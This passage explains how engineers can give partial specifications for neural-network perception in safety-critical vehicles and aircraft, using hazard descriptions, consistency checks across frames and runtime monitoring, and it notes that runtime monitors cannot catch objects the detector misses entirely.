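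- The reservoir contract prevents the water from running low without describing how the agent chooses its actions.
- The braking requirement covers every report, whatever the network has learned to call an obstacle.

Engineers can also replace a concept with a description of the hazard. "Any solid object more than 30 centimetres high" includes people, deer and lost suitcases, and testers can check the height with a tape measure. They can place such objects on a closed runway and know the ground truth without relying on labels. Some cases are still doubtful. *DL-SPICE* lists plastic bags filled with air or water among its examples of things that might fool a network, and whether such a bag is "solid" is debatable. But engineers can discuss these cases and record their decision.

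Partial specifications can also limit how a detector's reported positions change over time. If a detector places a parked van 40 metres ahead in one image and 10 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, at least one of the positions is wrong. A monitor can catch this without a description of what a van looks like. The survey also suggests neuro-symbolic AI, which combines such rules with neural networks. Training a network to follow a rule makes violations less likely, but only a check on its outputs can exclude them.

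Shahbeigi and Hawkins expect runtime monitoring to be essential for closing the gaps that partial specifications leave, though it can close only some of them. A monitor can reject a lane marking that is too short or a van whose reported position jumps, but if the detector misses a van completely, the monitor has no report to check. Only the detection rate covers that case, and engineers have to measure it before the aircraft enters service, in situations where they know the ground truth.
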